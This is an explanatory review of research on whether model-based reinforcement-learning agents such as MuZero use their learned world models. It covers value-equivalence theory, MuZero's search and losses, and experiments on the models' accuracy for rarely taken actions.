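# Whether model-based reinforcement-learning agents use the world models they learn

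## What it means for an agent to use its world model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Some agents also train a world model, a component that predicts the later internal states, rewards and sometimes observations that follow from the agent's actions. The usual reason for building a world model is that the agent can use it to test a course of action before trying it in the environment. Researchers disagree about how much this contributes to the performance of trained agents.

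The designers of a model-based agent decide which part of the network is the model and how to train it, so the model's existence is not in dispute. There is "no mystery involved", as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) puts it. But the model can predict badly, or it can predict well and still play no part in the agent's decisions. Having a model, having an accurate one and using it are therefore separate properties, and each needs its own evidence.

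### A maze with two exits

The basic terms are easiest to see in a small maze, such as the one that van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues built for *The LoCA Regret* (2020). It is a grid of 25 squares by 4 with two exits at opposite sides; call them west and east. Leaving by the west exit pays 4, leaving by the east exit pays 2, and every other move pays nothing. The state is the square on which the agent stands. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards that come later count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, and the value function of a policy π is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows π from there on:

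$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

With γ at 0.97, a square twelve moves from either exit is worth 4 × 0.97¹¹, or about 2.86, under a policy of walking straight west, and half that under a policy of walking east.

A model-free agent learns these values from experience alone. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the square it left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the square it reached. Information about a reward therefore spreads backwards through the maze only along paths the agent has walked. A model-based agent records what each move does and the reward it brings, and computes values from this record. It can combine single moves into a route it has never taken as a whole. Here, planning means using a model to evaluate possible courses of action before choosing one or before updating the policy.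 Search is planning that compares many candidate action sequences.

In a maze this small, the model can be a table. The agents under debate take in video-game screens or the joint angles of a simulated robot, and they use neural networks. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers, and the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The policy and value networks usually read the same vector. Some designers train the model to reproduce observations, while others train it only to give the right rewards and values. The second kind is called a value-equivalent model, and it could leave out the colour of the maze walls, which doesn't affect rewards or values. Running a model repeatedly on its own output produces a sequence of states and rewards called an imagined rollout.

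What a world model learns depends on which policy collected its training data, called the behaviour policy. Data are on-policy when they come from the policy that the agent is evaluating or improving, and off-policy when they come from another, such as an older version of the agent. If the behaviour policy has settled on walking west, a model trained on its data may predict the result of a step west almost perfectly and that of a step east poorly. A model's off-policy accuracy is how well it predicts the results of actions that the behaviour policy rarely or never takes. This matters a good deal for planning, because planning compares actions, and usually at least one of them is something the agent does not normally do.

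### Four jobs for one model

A learned model can help an agent in more than one way, and the ways are easy to run together. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, list better features, planned updates to the policy and values, and planned choice of actions, and remark that these benefits are "entangled in MuZero", the DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games by tree search through a learned model. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a further cut, between choosing actions during training and choosing them at evaluation. Put together, the two divisions give four jobs:

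1. The model's loss shapes the shared features. Errors in its predictions change the encoder too, so the latent state comes to carry information that the policy and value networks can exploit. In the maze, the encoder might learn to separate two squares that look alike and lead to different places. If this is all the loss does, it is an auxiliary loss: nothing in the agent uses the predictions to choose actions or to compute targets.
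2. The model produces training targets. The agent runs rollouts or a search in the model and trains its policy or value function towards the result.
3. The model picks the actions that gather training data. The agent searches before each move while it is still learning, so it visits other squares than it would have visited unaided and learns from other experience.
4. The model picks actions at test time, when training is over and the designers measure the score.

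Some of these jobs match an older distinction between background planning, which uses the model to update a policy (job 2), and decision-time planning, which uses it to select the next action (jobs 3 and 4). Hamrick and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Decision-time planners often adapt quickly to new situations but can fall short on tasks that need long-range reasoning. Background planners need less data than model-free agents but, like them, are brittle when test conditions differ from training.

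Agents combine these four jobs in different ways. MuZero uses its model for all four. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rollouts, then chooses actions with the policy alone. Muesli has a model much like MuZero's but acts directly with its policy network, and it uses the model to look one step ahead when computing updates. A classic model-predictive controller searches over short action sequences at every step, executes the first action, and searches again. It uses its model for little besides choosing actions. Whether an agent uses its model therefore has to be answered separately for each job, because an agent can use its model for one job and not the others.

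How an agent uses its world model matters in practice. Search at every step takes computation, and Hamrick and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to leave search out at test time where it adds almost nothing. Van Seijen and colleagues see reuse as the main promise of models: an agent that has learned how its environment works should need much less data to learn another task there. A model that only improved the agent's features during training might not reduce the data needed in this way.

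### The positions in dispute

On one view, the agent plans with its model, and its performance depends on that planning. Designers usually present such systems this way, and there is direct evidence for it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero agents trained on two small control problems and the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, the agents scored substantially better with search than when they sampled actions from the policy prior, the policy network's own action probabilities.

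The opposing view treats the model as an auxiliary training signal. On this view, learning to predict the future forces the network to build good features, and those features account for the agent's performance. Muesli is a natural example. Hessel and colleagues present its model learning as an auxiliary loss and report that the agent matches MuZero on Atari without deep search. However, Muesli still uses its model to compute targets, through the one-step look-ahead in its updates. He and colleagues lean in a similar direction despite their own result on search. They found MuZero's model too inaccurate on unfamiliar policies to support much improvement by planning, and they speculate that its main contribution may be a more powerful representation of values and policies.

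Hamrick and colleagues take an intermediate position, that planning matters in learning and hardly at all in acting. They switched MuZero's search on and off in different roles across eight tasks and concluded that search helps most by providing better targets for the policy and better data to learn from. Searching at evaluation improved performance only slightly in most of the tasks. The clear exceptions were Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and Go on a 9×9 board.

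These views make different predictions, so experiments can distinguish them. If the agent relies on planning when it acts, disabling search at test time should lower its score. If the model is only an auxiliary signal, removing the loss should lower the score, but disabling search in both training and testing should not, as long as the loss is kept. If the intermediate view is right, the score should fall only when search is disabled during training.

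### Why neither a high score nor a decodable future is enough

An agent with a model may learn faster than its model-free rivals for reasons other than the model. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that learning speed on a single task mixes the effect of model-based learning with those of representation learning, generalization and exploration. In their maze, they compared Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, with a planner that built a table of transitions and rewards. The planner used value iteration, which recomputes the value of every square from its neighbours until the values stop changing. The experimenters handicapped it by adding an irrelevant random variable that made its state space five times larger, the equivalent of poor features. The two learners performed similarly when learning the task from scratch. Their regret, roughly the training time lost before an agent reliably reaches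 the right exit, was about 30,100 steps for the model-free learner and 33,000 for the planner. The model-free learner's better features had made up for its lack of a model, so nobody could have told from the scores which learner was which.

Another common approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the future from the agent's internal activity. A successful probe suggests that the agent looks ahead, but the inference is weak because a network can contain information that no later computation uses. It is even weaker for agents with a world model, because their latent states are trained to contain information about the future, and a successful probe may confirm only that this training worked.

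To show that an agent uses information decoded from its activity, researchers need to alter that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for DRC, an agent without any explicit model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers first probed for concepts relevant to planning and examined how plans formed in the agent's activity. They then altered those plans and checked that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. DRC also benefits from extra computation at test time, as a planner would, despite having no explicit model. Planning-like behaviour in an agent that does contain a model could therefore also come from something other than the model.

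### Three ways to test for use

One kind of test measures the model's accuracy on unfamiliar actions. He and colleagues took a state, listed every possible action sequence of a fixed length, and compared the discounted reward that each sequence really earns with the reward that the model predicts for it:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k\right|$$

Here r is the true reward, u the model's prediction and h the length of the sequence. They then ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. The measure compares rewards and ignores latent states, which is fair to a value-equivalent model. Its results indicate a limit on what planning can achieve, because more searching in a model that undervalues the eastward route will not reveal that the route is good. The results do not show whether the agent uses its model. An agent may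 ignore an accurate model, and it may still benefit from an inaccurate one if the policy prior steers the search towards familiar actions, where the predictions are accurate. He and colleagues found that MuZero's prior does steer the search this way.

A more direct approach is to remove or replace part or all of the search and measure the change in score. Hamrick and colleagues let the policy prior choose actions in place of the search, cut the search to one step when computing targets, and in some runs swapped the learned model for the environment's true simulator. Because each change affects a particular job, a drop in score is causal evidence about that job. If the score doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. MuZero trains its policy network to imitate its search, so by the end of training the network may already have learned most of what the search could add. The policy may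 also be close to the best possible on that task, leaving little room for improvement, which He and colleagues raise as one explanation of Hamrick's result. Even when search does help, the model may not account for all of the benefit, since MuZero's search also relies on a separately trained value network to evaluate the positions where it stops. To see what the model contributed, He and colleagues replaced that network's estimates with rollouts in the model for their planning experiments. Removing search also leaves the model's loss running, so measuring job 1 requires an agent trained without that loss.

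The remaining kind of test changes the environment and measures whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. Van Seijen and colleagues adapted it from neuroscience experiments that distinguish habit from deliberation in humans and animals. The agent first trains in a maze until its estimates stop changing, and learns to go west. The experimenters then cut the reward at the west exit from 4 to 1 and start the agent only in a small area around that exit, behind a one-way passage, so that it experiences the change but sees no other part of the maze. Finally, they let it train in the whole maze, and at intervals they start it near the middle and record how often it reaches the east exit in time. An agent that plans with an accurate model should turn east at once, although it has not been in the middle since the change. A model-free agent has to repeat the old route many times before the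 lower reward changes its estimates for the middle of the maze.

The table method with value iteration behaved as expected in theory. Its regret after the change was zero, even when the experimenters gave it the fivefold state space or slowed its learning by a factor of ten. Sarsa(λ), which had looked similar on the single task, lost about 14,900 steps.

Passing this test is good evidence of model-based behaviour, though van Seijen and colleagues grant that very different internal processes can generate similar behaviour. Failing it is harder to interpret. They also ran a learner with the same table model and a weaker planner, which used the model at every step but updated only the value of the current square instead of working through the whole maze. It lost about 1,700 steps after the change, and about 15,700 when irrelevant features made the state space ten times larger. The second result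 was slightly worse than that of model-free Sarsa(λ) without the irrelevant features. An agent that fails to turn east may therefore have a poor model, or a sound model with a planner too weak to update values across the maze after the change.

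## How MuZero learns and searches its model

MuZero is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which searched using a simulator of the game's rules. The simulator worked out the position after each candidate move, listed the legal moves and recognised the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model. This made the same kind of search possible in Atari games, where the agent has no access to the rules. MuZero still checks which moves are legal in the current position, but deeper in the search it relies on the network having learned to give little probability to moves that never occur in its training data.

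### Three functions and three losses

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, and the latent state is a stack of 256 grids of 6×6 numbers. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. Together, h and g make up the world model. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns the policy prior and a value estimate.

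$$z_t^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (u_t^k,\, z_t^{k+1}) = g(z_t^k, a_{t+k}), \qquad (p_t^k,\, v_t^k) = f(z_t^k)$$

Here o is an observation, a an action, z a latent state, u a predicted reward, p the policy prior and v the value estimate. The subscript gives the real time step, and the superscript counts the steps taken inside the model since then. The function g is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same result.

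To train the network, MuZero draws a stretch of play from its stored games. It encodes the situation at the start of the stretch with h and then applies g repeatedly, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. This is the unroll, and its length K is 5 in all of Schrittwieser and colleagues' experiments. Along the way, MuZero compares its predictions with targets from the real game:

$$L_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ell^r(r_{t+k},\, u_t^k) \;+\; \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell^v(G_{t+k},\, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\, p_t^k)\Big]$$

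(The full loss also has a standard penalty on large network weights.) The target for the reward is the reward r that the agent received. The target for the policy prior is π, the share of visits that each action got in the search MuZero ran at that point of the game. The value target G combines real rewards with a later search result:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

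In this formula, ν is the search's estimate of the value n steps later, and n is 10 in Atari. In board games, the target is the game's final result. Gradients from all three losses flow back through every application of g and into h, so the losses also shape the shared features.

None of the losses compares the latent state that g predicts with the one that h computes from the next real observation, and none trains the model to reconstruct the observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues left these constraints out on purpose, so that the latent state could take whatever form best supports predictions of rewards, values and policies. In the maze, the latent state that g predicts for a step east need not resemble the one that h computes when the agent arrives there, so a mismatch between the two doesn't prove that the model is bad.

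The unroll also limits what the model learns about actions the agent didn't take. During training, g receives only actions from stored games, so a sequence the agent never tried adds nothing to the loss. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old games again with the latest network to get fresher targets for the policy and values, but the actions fed to g and the rewards compared with its predictions still come from the original games.

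### How the search chooses actions

At every move, MuZero runs a Monte-Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current latent state, each branch is an action, and every other node is a latent state that g has predicted. Each round of the search, called a simulation, adds one node to the tree. It starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches one that has no node yet. There g computes the reward and the new latent state, and f supplies a policy prior and a value estimate for that state. MuZero then works back up the path. For each branch, it sums the discounted predicted rewards from that branch onwards and the discounted value estimate of the new node, then averages the total into the branch's running value Q.

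On the way down, MuZero takes the action that maximises

$$\bar Q(z,a) \;+\; P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

The first term is the action's running value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values seen in the tree so far. It favours actions that have had high values in the search. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often. P is the policy prior at that node and N counts visits, so the bonus grows as the search visits the node and shrinks each time it picks that action. Since P multiplies the whole bonus, an action with a tenth of another's prior probability gets a tenth of the bonus at equal visit counts. The constants c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652 keep the last bracket between 1.25 and about 1.29 for searches of the size MuZero runs.

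Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the simulations, MuZero samples its real move from the visit counts at the root, favouring the most visited action more strongly as training goes on. The search can go deeper than the five-step rollouts used in training.

### The search as a limited change to the policy

MuZero's designers inherited the selection rule from AlphaZero, where it was a hand-made heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that it has a simple interpretation. As the simulations accumulate, the visit shares at a node approach the policy that solves

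$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(P, y)\Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where y ranges over all possible policies at that node, q(a) is the search's value for action a, N is the total number of visits, |A| is the number of actions and c is the constant of about 1.25. The first part rewards a policy for choosing actions with high values. The second part penalises it for moving away from the prior, with the distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)). The solution is

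$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, P(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action therefore gains probability if its value is high, but in proportion to what the prior gave it. As N grows, λ shrinks and the values count for more.

The proof shows that the selection rule always picks the action whose next visit would raise this objective fastest. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, each action's share of visits would differ from the solution by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With Atari's 18 actions, that is 0.25 after 50 simulations and 0.02 after 800, so a short search only roughly approximates the ideal solution. Grill and colleagues tested how much this matters by building a version of MuZero that uses the exact solution. On Ms. Pac-Man, it learned faster and scored much higher than the original when both had 5 simulations per move. The two performed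 similarly from about 24 simulations upwards, although the exact version kept an advantage at 50 on several other Atari games. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target for the policy network.

Some model-free algorithms update their policies by raising expected value while penalising distance from the old policy. MuZero's search does something very similar, except that it gets the values q by running the learned model and applying the value network at the end. So if the model helps at this step, it does so by making q more accurate than a model-free estimate would be. The penalty limits how far a wrong q can move the policy after a short search.

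### Which models are good enough for planning

Since MuZero's latent states have no fixed meaning, a definition of a correct model has to rest on what the model is for. The usual one comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the Bellman operator of a policy π, which takes any function v of the state and looks one step ahead:

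$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big], \qquad A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here S′ is the state that follows s and A. A model has its own version of this operator, computed with the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if both versions of the operator produce the same result for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

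A small set of policies and functions leaves the model a lot of freedom, and a larger one leaves less. Grimm and colleagues put a number on this for the case in which the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m sufficiently different policies and k independent functions, the value-equivalent transition models form a space of dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

In a grid of 100 squares with four moves, m can reach 4 and k can reach 100. At those limits the bound is zero and only the true transitions remain. With no constraints, the space of models has 39,600 dimensions. With one policy, the bound is at least 30,000 however many functions the set contains, because one policy gives too little information about the separate effects of the four moves.

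A model that must give the right answer for every possible function has to describe even irrelevant detail, which planning doesn't need. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies the operator repeatedly. In the limit, the starting function no longer matters and the result is the policy's value function. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Such a model can still differ from the environment in other ways. In a four-room grid world, Grimm and colleagues sampled one that allowed many diagonal moves the real grid forbids, yet it gave the correct value for every policy.

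If a model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, meaning those that always choose the same action in the same state, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Without further information about the environment, no smaller set of policies guarantees this, because a policy left out might be the only optimal one. The model could then undervalue that policy and still meet the equivalence requirement, and a perfect planner would return a worse policy. The guarantee also assumes exact equivalence, and Grimm and colleagues left the effects of approximation to later work.

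### What MuZero's loss guarantees

*Proper Value Equivalence* connects this theory to MuZero through a simplified loss. It drops the policy term, uses squared errors on plain numbers in place of MuZero's categorical predictions, and treats the search's value estimates as equal to those of the value network:

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(G_{t+k} - v_t^k\big)^2 + \big(r_{t+k} - u_t^k\big)^2\Big]$$

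For the behaviour policy π and some constant C, the average of this loss satisfies

$$C \cdot E_{d_\pi}\big[\ell(S_t)\big] \;\ge\; \big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K} v_\pi \big\rVert^2_{d_\pi}$$

The right-hand side is the error found by starting from the true values of π, looking K steps ahead in the model under π, and comparing the result with the true values. It is zero when the model is proper value equivalent for π. A low training loss therefore forces this error to be low. The derivation first uses the fact that the average squared error over individual games is at least as large as the squared error of the average prediction. It then splits the error on the right into a part due to the value network and a part due to the model, and the training loss bounds both.

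The bound covers only π because the loss is computed only on action sequences that π chose, with d_π weighting each state by how often π visits it. A sequence that π follows once in 400 games has a weight of 1/400 in the average, however badly the model predicts it. The proof also assumes that the value network's worst error at any state is at most a fixed multiple of its average error over the states that π visits. Grimm and colleagues call this kind of assumption modest. It is least plausible for states that π almost never reaches, because there is very little data there to reduce the error.

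One remedy is to train the model to predict the values of more policies. Grimm and colleagues did this with stored earlier versions of the agent's policy and value function, correcting for the difference between the old policies and the one that collected the data. Over 57 Atari games and 500 million frames, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score. Their baseline used no stored games, and they note that the standard MuZero, which learns from a buffer of games played by its older versions, may already get some of the same benefit. A few past versions of one agent are still only a small fraction of all deterministic policies.

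The loss has a separate weakness with random models, which MuZero avoids by keeping g deterministic. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed that when a model samples its next state, the training loss equals the intended loss plus the variance of the predicted values. The loss therefore favours models whose futures vary too little, even with data that cover every action. It is also biased when used to train the value function. Voelcker and colleagues proved that deterministic models can be enough to predict one-step values correctly even in a random environment.

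### A two-step example

The gap between the behaviour policy and all other policies is easy to see in an invented task with two steps. At each step the agent goes left (L) or right (R), and it receives a single undiscounted reward at the end. The behaviour policy goes left with probability 0.95 at both steps. A model has learned every reward except the one for going right twice:

| Sequence | Probability under the behaviour policy | True reward | Model's prediction |
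|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.9025 | 1 | 1 |
| LR | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| RL | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| RR | 0.0025 | 5 | 0 |

The true value of the behaviour policy is 0.9025 × 1 + 0.0025 × 5 = 0.915. The model gives 0.9025, which is too low by 0.0125, or about 1.4 per cent. The same model is wrong by 5 for the policy "always right", the best of the four fixed sequences, and exact for the other three. More accuracy on the behaviour policy would not necessarily correct this. A model that predicted 1.014 for LL and still 0 for RR would value the behaviour policy almost perfectly from the start state, but would still be wrong by 5 for "always right".

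MuZero's actual loss is stricter than this average because it compares rewards sequence by sequence. With unlimited data and capacity, training on it would eventually correct the prediction for RR, but the behaviour policy produces RR only once in 400 episodes on average. Until the prediction is corrected, a search through all four sequences in the model returns LL and a reward of 1, although a reward of 5 is available.

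Grill and colleagues' formula shows what a MuZero-style search would do here, assuming the policy prior equals the behaviour policy and the search has found the best continuation after each first move. After 50 simulations, λ is 0.17. The probability of going right at the first step is then 0.80 with an accurate model and 0.007 with the flawed one, compared with 0.05 under the prior. After 800 simulations with the flawed model, it falls to 0.002. More search makes the mistake worse because the penalty for leaving the prior weakens while the wrong values stay the same.

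The prior can keep the search from finding the good route even when the model is accurate. Suppose the search has so far tried only left, and left's rescaled value is close to 1. The untried action, right, has a running value of 0 and a bonus of 1.25 × 0.05 × √N, or about 0.44 after 50 simulations. Without added exploration noise, the search would first try right after nearly 300 simulations. Grill and colleagues list this as a weakness of short searches, because the search needs a large simulation budget before it samples some actions even once.

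Search errors also affect the data the agent collects. If the agent acted on the flawed 50-simulation result, it would go right at the first step with probability 0.007. The model assigns both second moves the same value after that, so the search would not shift the prior of 0.05 for going right again. The agent would then experience RR about once in 2,700 episodes instead of once in 400, and would take correspondingly longer to collect the data that could correct its model.

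## How accurate MuZero's model is for actions it rarely takes

He and colleagues tested whether trained MuZero models have the same fault as the invented model in the two-step example. They chose three fully observable, deterministic environments, the setting that MuZero was designed for. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, it lands a small craft by firing its engines. In the Atari game Breakout, it bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They trained 30 agents on each of the two control problems and, according to their main text, 20 on Breakout, though their list of settings gives only ten random seeds. Training took 100,000 steps in Cart Pole, a million in Lunar Lander and 500,000 in Breakout. They saved each network at several points during training so they could test early and late versions of the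 same agent.

### Errors on the agent's own policy

He and colleagues extended their error measure from a single action sequence to a policy π by averaging over the sequences of a given length, the horizon, that the policy would produce:

$$\Big|\,E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,v^{a}(s_t)-\hat v^{a}(s_t)\,\big]\Big|$$

Here v^a is the true discounted reward of sequence a from state s_t, and v̂^a is the model's prediction. The measure averages over sequences before taking the absolute value, so an overestimate for one sequence can cancel an underestimate for another. A low error for a policy therefore doesn't mean that the model is right about each sequence. The measure doesn't use the value network and tests only the encoder and the dynamics function.

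The easiest policy for the model to evaluate is the behaviour policy, which in MuZero is the policy produced by the search. He et al. sampled states that the agent visits and evaluated this policy over horizons up to the training unroll length, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The errors were close to zero at short horizons but grew with the horizon in all three environments, even though the training loss covers all of these steps. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that supplied their data. The errors fell towards the end of training, perhaps because the policies had settled. However, each network was tested on states that its own policy visits, so errors from different stages of training are not strictly comparable.

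### Rare sequences and later policies

He and colleagues tested unfamiliar actions using every possible eight-action sequence in Cart Pole and every possible four-action sequence in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions and the others have four, so there were 256 sequences per state in each environment. They ranked the sequences by probability and averaged the errors at each rank across states and agents. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The trend became clearer with more training, possibly because the policies were becoming more deterministic, so the agents departed less often from their favoured actions.

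Rarity may be only part of the explanation. A good Cart Pole policy avoids action sequences that tip the pole over. The reward stops in those sequences, which may be harder to predict than a reward of 1 at every step.

Another of their experiments partly addresses this problem by using policies that would be worth adopting. He and colleagues used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's behaviour policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. A skilled Cart Pole policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, which is easy to predict, so the early models probably failed because they lacked experience with such play. This seriously limits planning, whose purpose is to find such better policies.

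The effect was weaker in Breakout. He and colleagues suggest that five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards there. Atari agents usually hold each action for four frames, so five steps cover about a third of a second, often less time than the ball needs to travel from the paddle to the bricks. When they repeated the test with a horizon of 50 steps in all three environments, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies from different stages was more pronounced. Some of the increase in error comes from the horizon alone, which is five to ten times as long as any used to train the models.

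### Planning with the model alone

He and colleagues then tested how much these errors limit planning. They replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model and capped the planning horizon at 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They also ran the same search with the environment's true dynamics, so that any gap between the two would show the effect of the model's errors. They ran both versions with the policy prior and again with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability, and they call the search with the uniform prior "free search".

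| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree after some training, but far less well than with the true model | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations; the gain is small beside that with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations; the gain is small beside that with the true model |
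| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but does not beat the policy network alone |

This test is harsher than MuZero's ordinary search. Random rollouts include many actions that the agent would not choose, and some ran far longer than the unrolls used in training. The maximum rollout length was nearly 13 times the training unroll length in Lunar Lander, more than six times in Breakout, and 1.6 times in Cart Pole, the only environment where free search worked at all. The complete failures therefore probably come from both errors on rare actions and errors that build up over long rollouts.

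MuZero's real search avoids much of this by calling the value network at each new node. That may explain why, in Breakout, agents that searched with the value network scored well above their policy networks, while search with the model alone couldn't beat the policy network. The value network probably supplies a large part of the benefit of search in that game.

### How the policy prior limits the damage

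With an accurate model, a policy prior mainly speeds up the search. A search with a uniform prior should eventually find the same good actions, and its disadvantage did shrink as He and colleagues ran more simulations with the true model. With the learned model, the disadvantage was larger in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and extra simulations did not quickly remove it, so the prior must have been doing more than speeding up the search.

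He and colleagues' explanation is that the prior makes the search spend most of its simulations on the actions the prior favours. Those actions are common in the training data, so the model predicts them best.

In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's errors on the trajectories simulated by the search were smaller with the policy prior than with a uniform prior. The search's visits also stayed closer to the policy network's probabilities with the policy prior. This is good evidence that the policy prior reduces errors by keeping the search near actions the policy network favours, though it comes from one environment at one early stage of training. The prior can also keep the search away from a good action, as it did in the two-step example, where that action had a low prior.

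Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, found a related weakness in MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero that learns entirely from recorded games and so can't correct its model by trying things out. On three small control tasks, its scores fell as they removed data and were poor with 1 per cent left. It also did badly when it used many simulations to search deeply, and limiting the depth removed much of the problem. They attribute this to deep searches reaching situations the data don't cover, where each wrong prediction becomes the input to the next.

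Liu and colleagues' own agent looks only one step ahead in the model. It also has a loss that pulls its policy towards the better actions in the recorded data, a more explicit version of the protection that He and colleagues attribute to the prior. On 12 Atari games, this agent reached 194 per cent of the normalised score of the agent that had collected the data, compared with 151 per cent for MuZero Unplugged. The two agents differed in both respects, so the Atari scores don't show which change mattered more. The depth experiment is less confounded because it varied the search within MuZero Unplugged itself. In a separate test on Ms. Pac-Man, the one-step agent did worse without the added loss, and Liu and colleagues found that the loss mattered most when data were scarce.

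A prior can also come from outside the agent's experience. *PriorZero* (2026) describes a text-adventure agent that uses a language model's action probabilities at the root of its search. In one situation, the language model strongly favoured going west while the world model still favoured north, and the combined search freed the agent from a loop. Such a prior can protect the agent by directing the search to good actions that the world model undervalues, though it need not favour actions that the world model predicts well.

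### Following the latent states

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) also examined the latent states that MuZero's model predicts. The researchers trained small MuZero agents on Cart Pole and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each latent state had only four or eight numbers, few enough to plot usefully. They traced a successful Mountain Car run twice, first by encoding every real observation, then by encoding only the first observation and using the dynamics function to predict the later states from the same actions. The two paths separated, and the predicted latent states seemed to occupy a completely different region from the encoded ones.

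De Vries and colleagues worry that the separation wastes data, even though it is not in itself a prediction error. What the network learns about encoded states may not carry over to predicted ones. They tried adding two losses. One penalised the distance between the encoded and predicted states, and the other trained a decoder to reconstruct the real observation from the predicted state. Both made learning faster in Mountain Car, though every version reached the same final performance. Neither helped in Cart Pole. MuZero solved that task in roughly 75 per cent of runs, while AlphaZero, which has the true model, solved it consistently. They suspect that the extra losses help most where rewards are sparse, as in Mountain Car, because rewards alone then give the network little to learn from.

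They also showed their Mountain Car agents the real state only at intervals, so the agents had to rely on the model in between. All versions still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, even though they were trained with unrolls of only three steps. One version with the distance penalty still solved it with up to 200 steps between observations.

The blindfold test measures something different from He and colleagues' test, which may explain why a blindfolded agent can succeed despite the growing errors they found. An agent that succeeds is mostly following a route it has practised, where the model should be most accurate. It only needs predictions good enough to pick the right action, whereas He and colleagues required the model to predict the total reward correctly. The blindfold results also come from a single repetition.

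Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, applied decoding to larger games. They trained one agent each on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and gave each agent a decoder that turned latent states back into boards or screens. The Atari agents also had a loss that pulled predicted latent states towards encoded ones. The decoder changed playing strength only moderately in most games, although the Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 3,733 to 4,529. Because of these additions, the models are similar but not identical to standard MuZero's.

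In the board games, the decoded positions stayed clear over short unrolls but were blurry by 20 steps. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or disappeared sooner. When Guei and colleagues unrolled the models from the start of a game to its end, the decoded boards still followed the actual game fairly well. The decoded Atari screens did so only when the model restarted from an observation five steps earlier, which was also the unroll length used in training.

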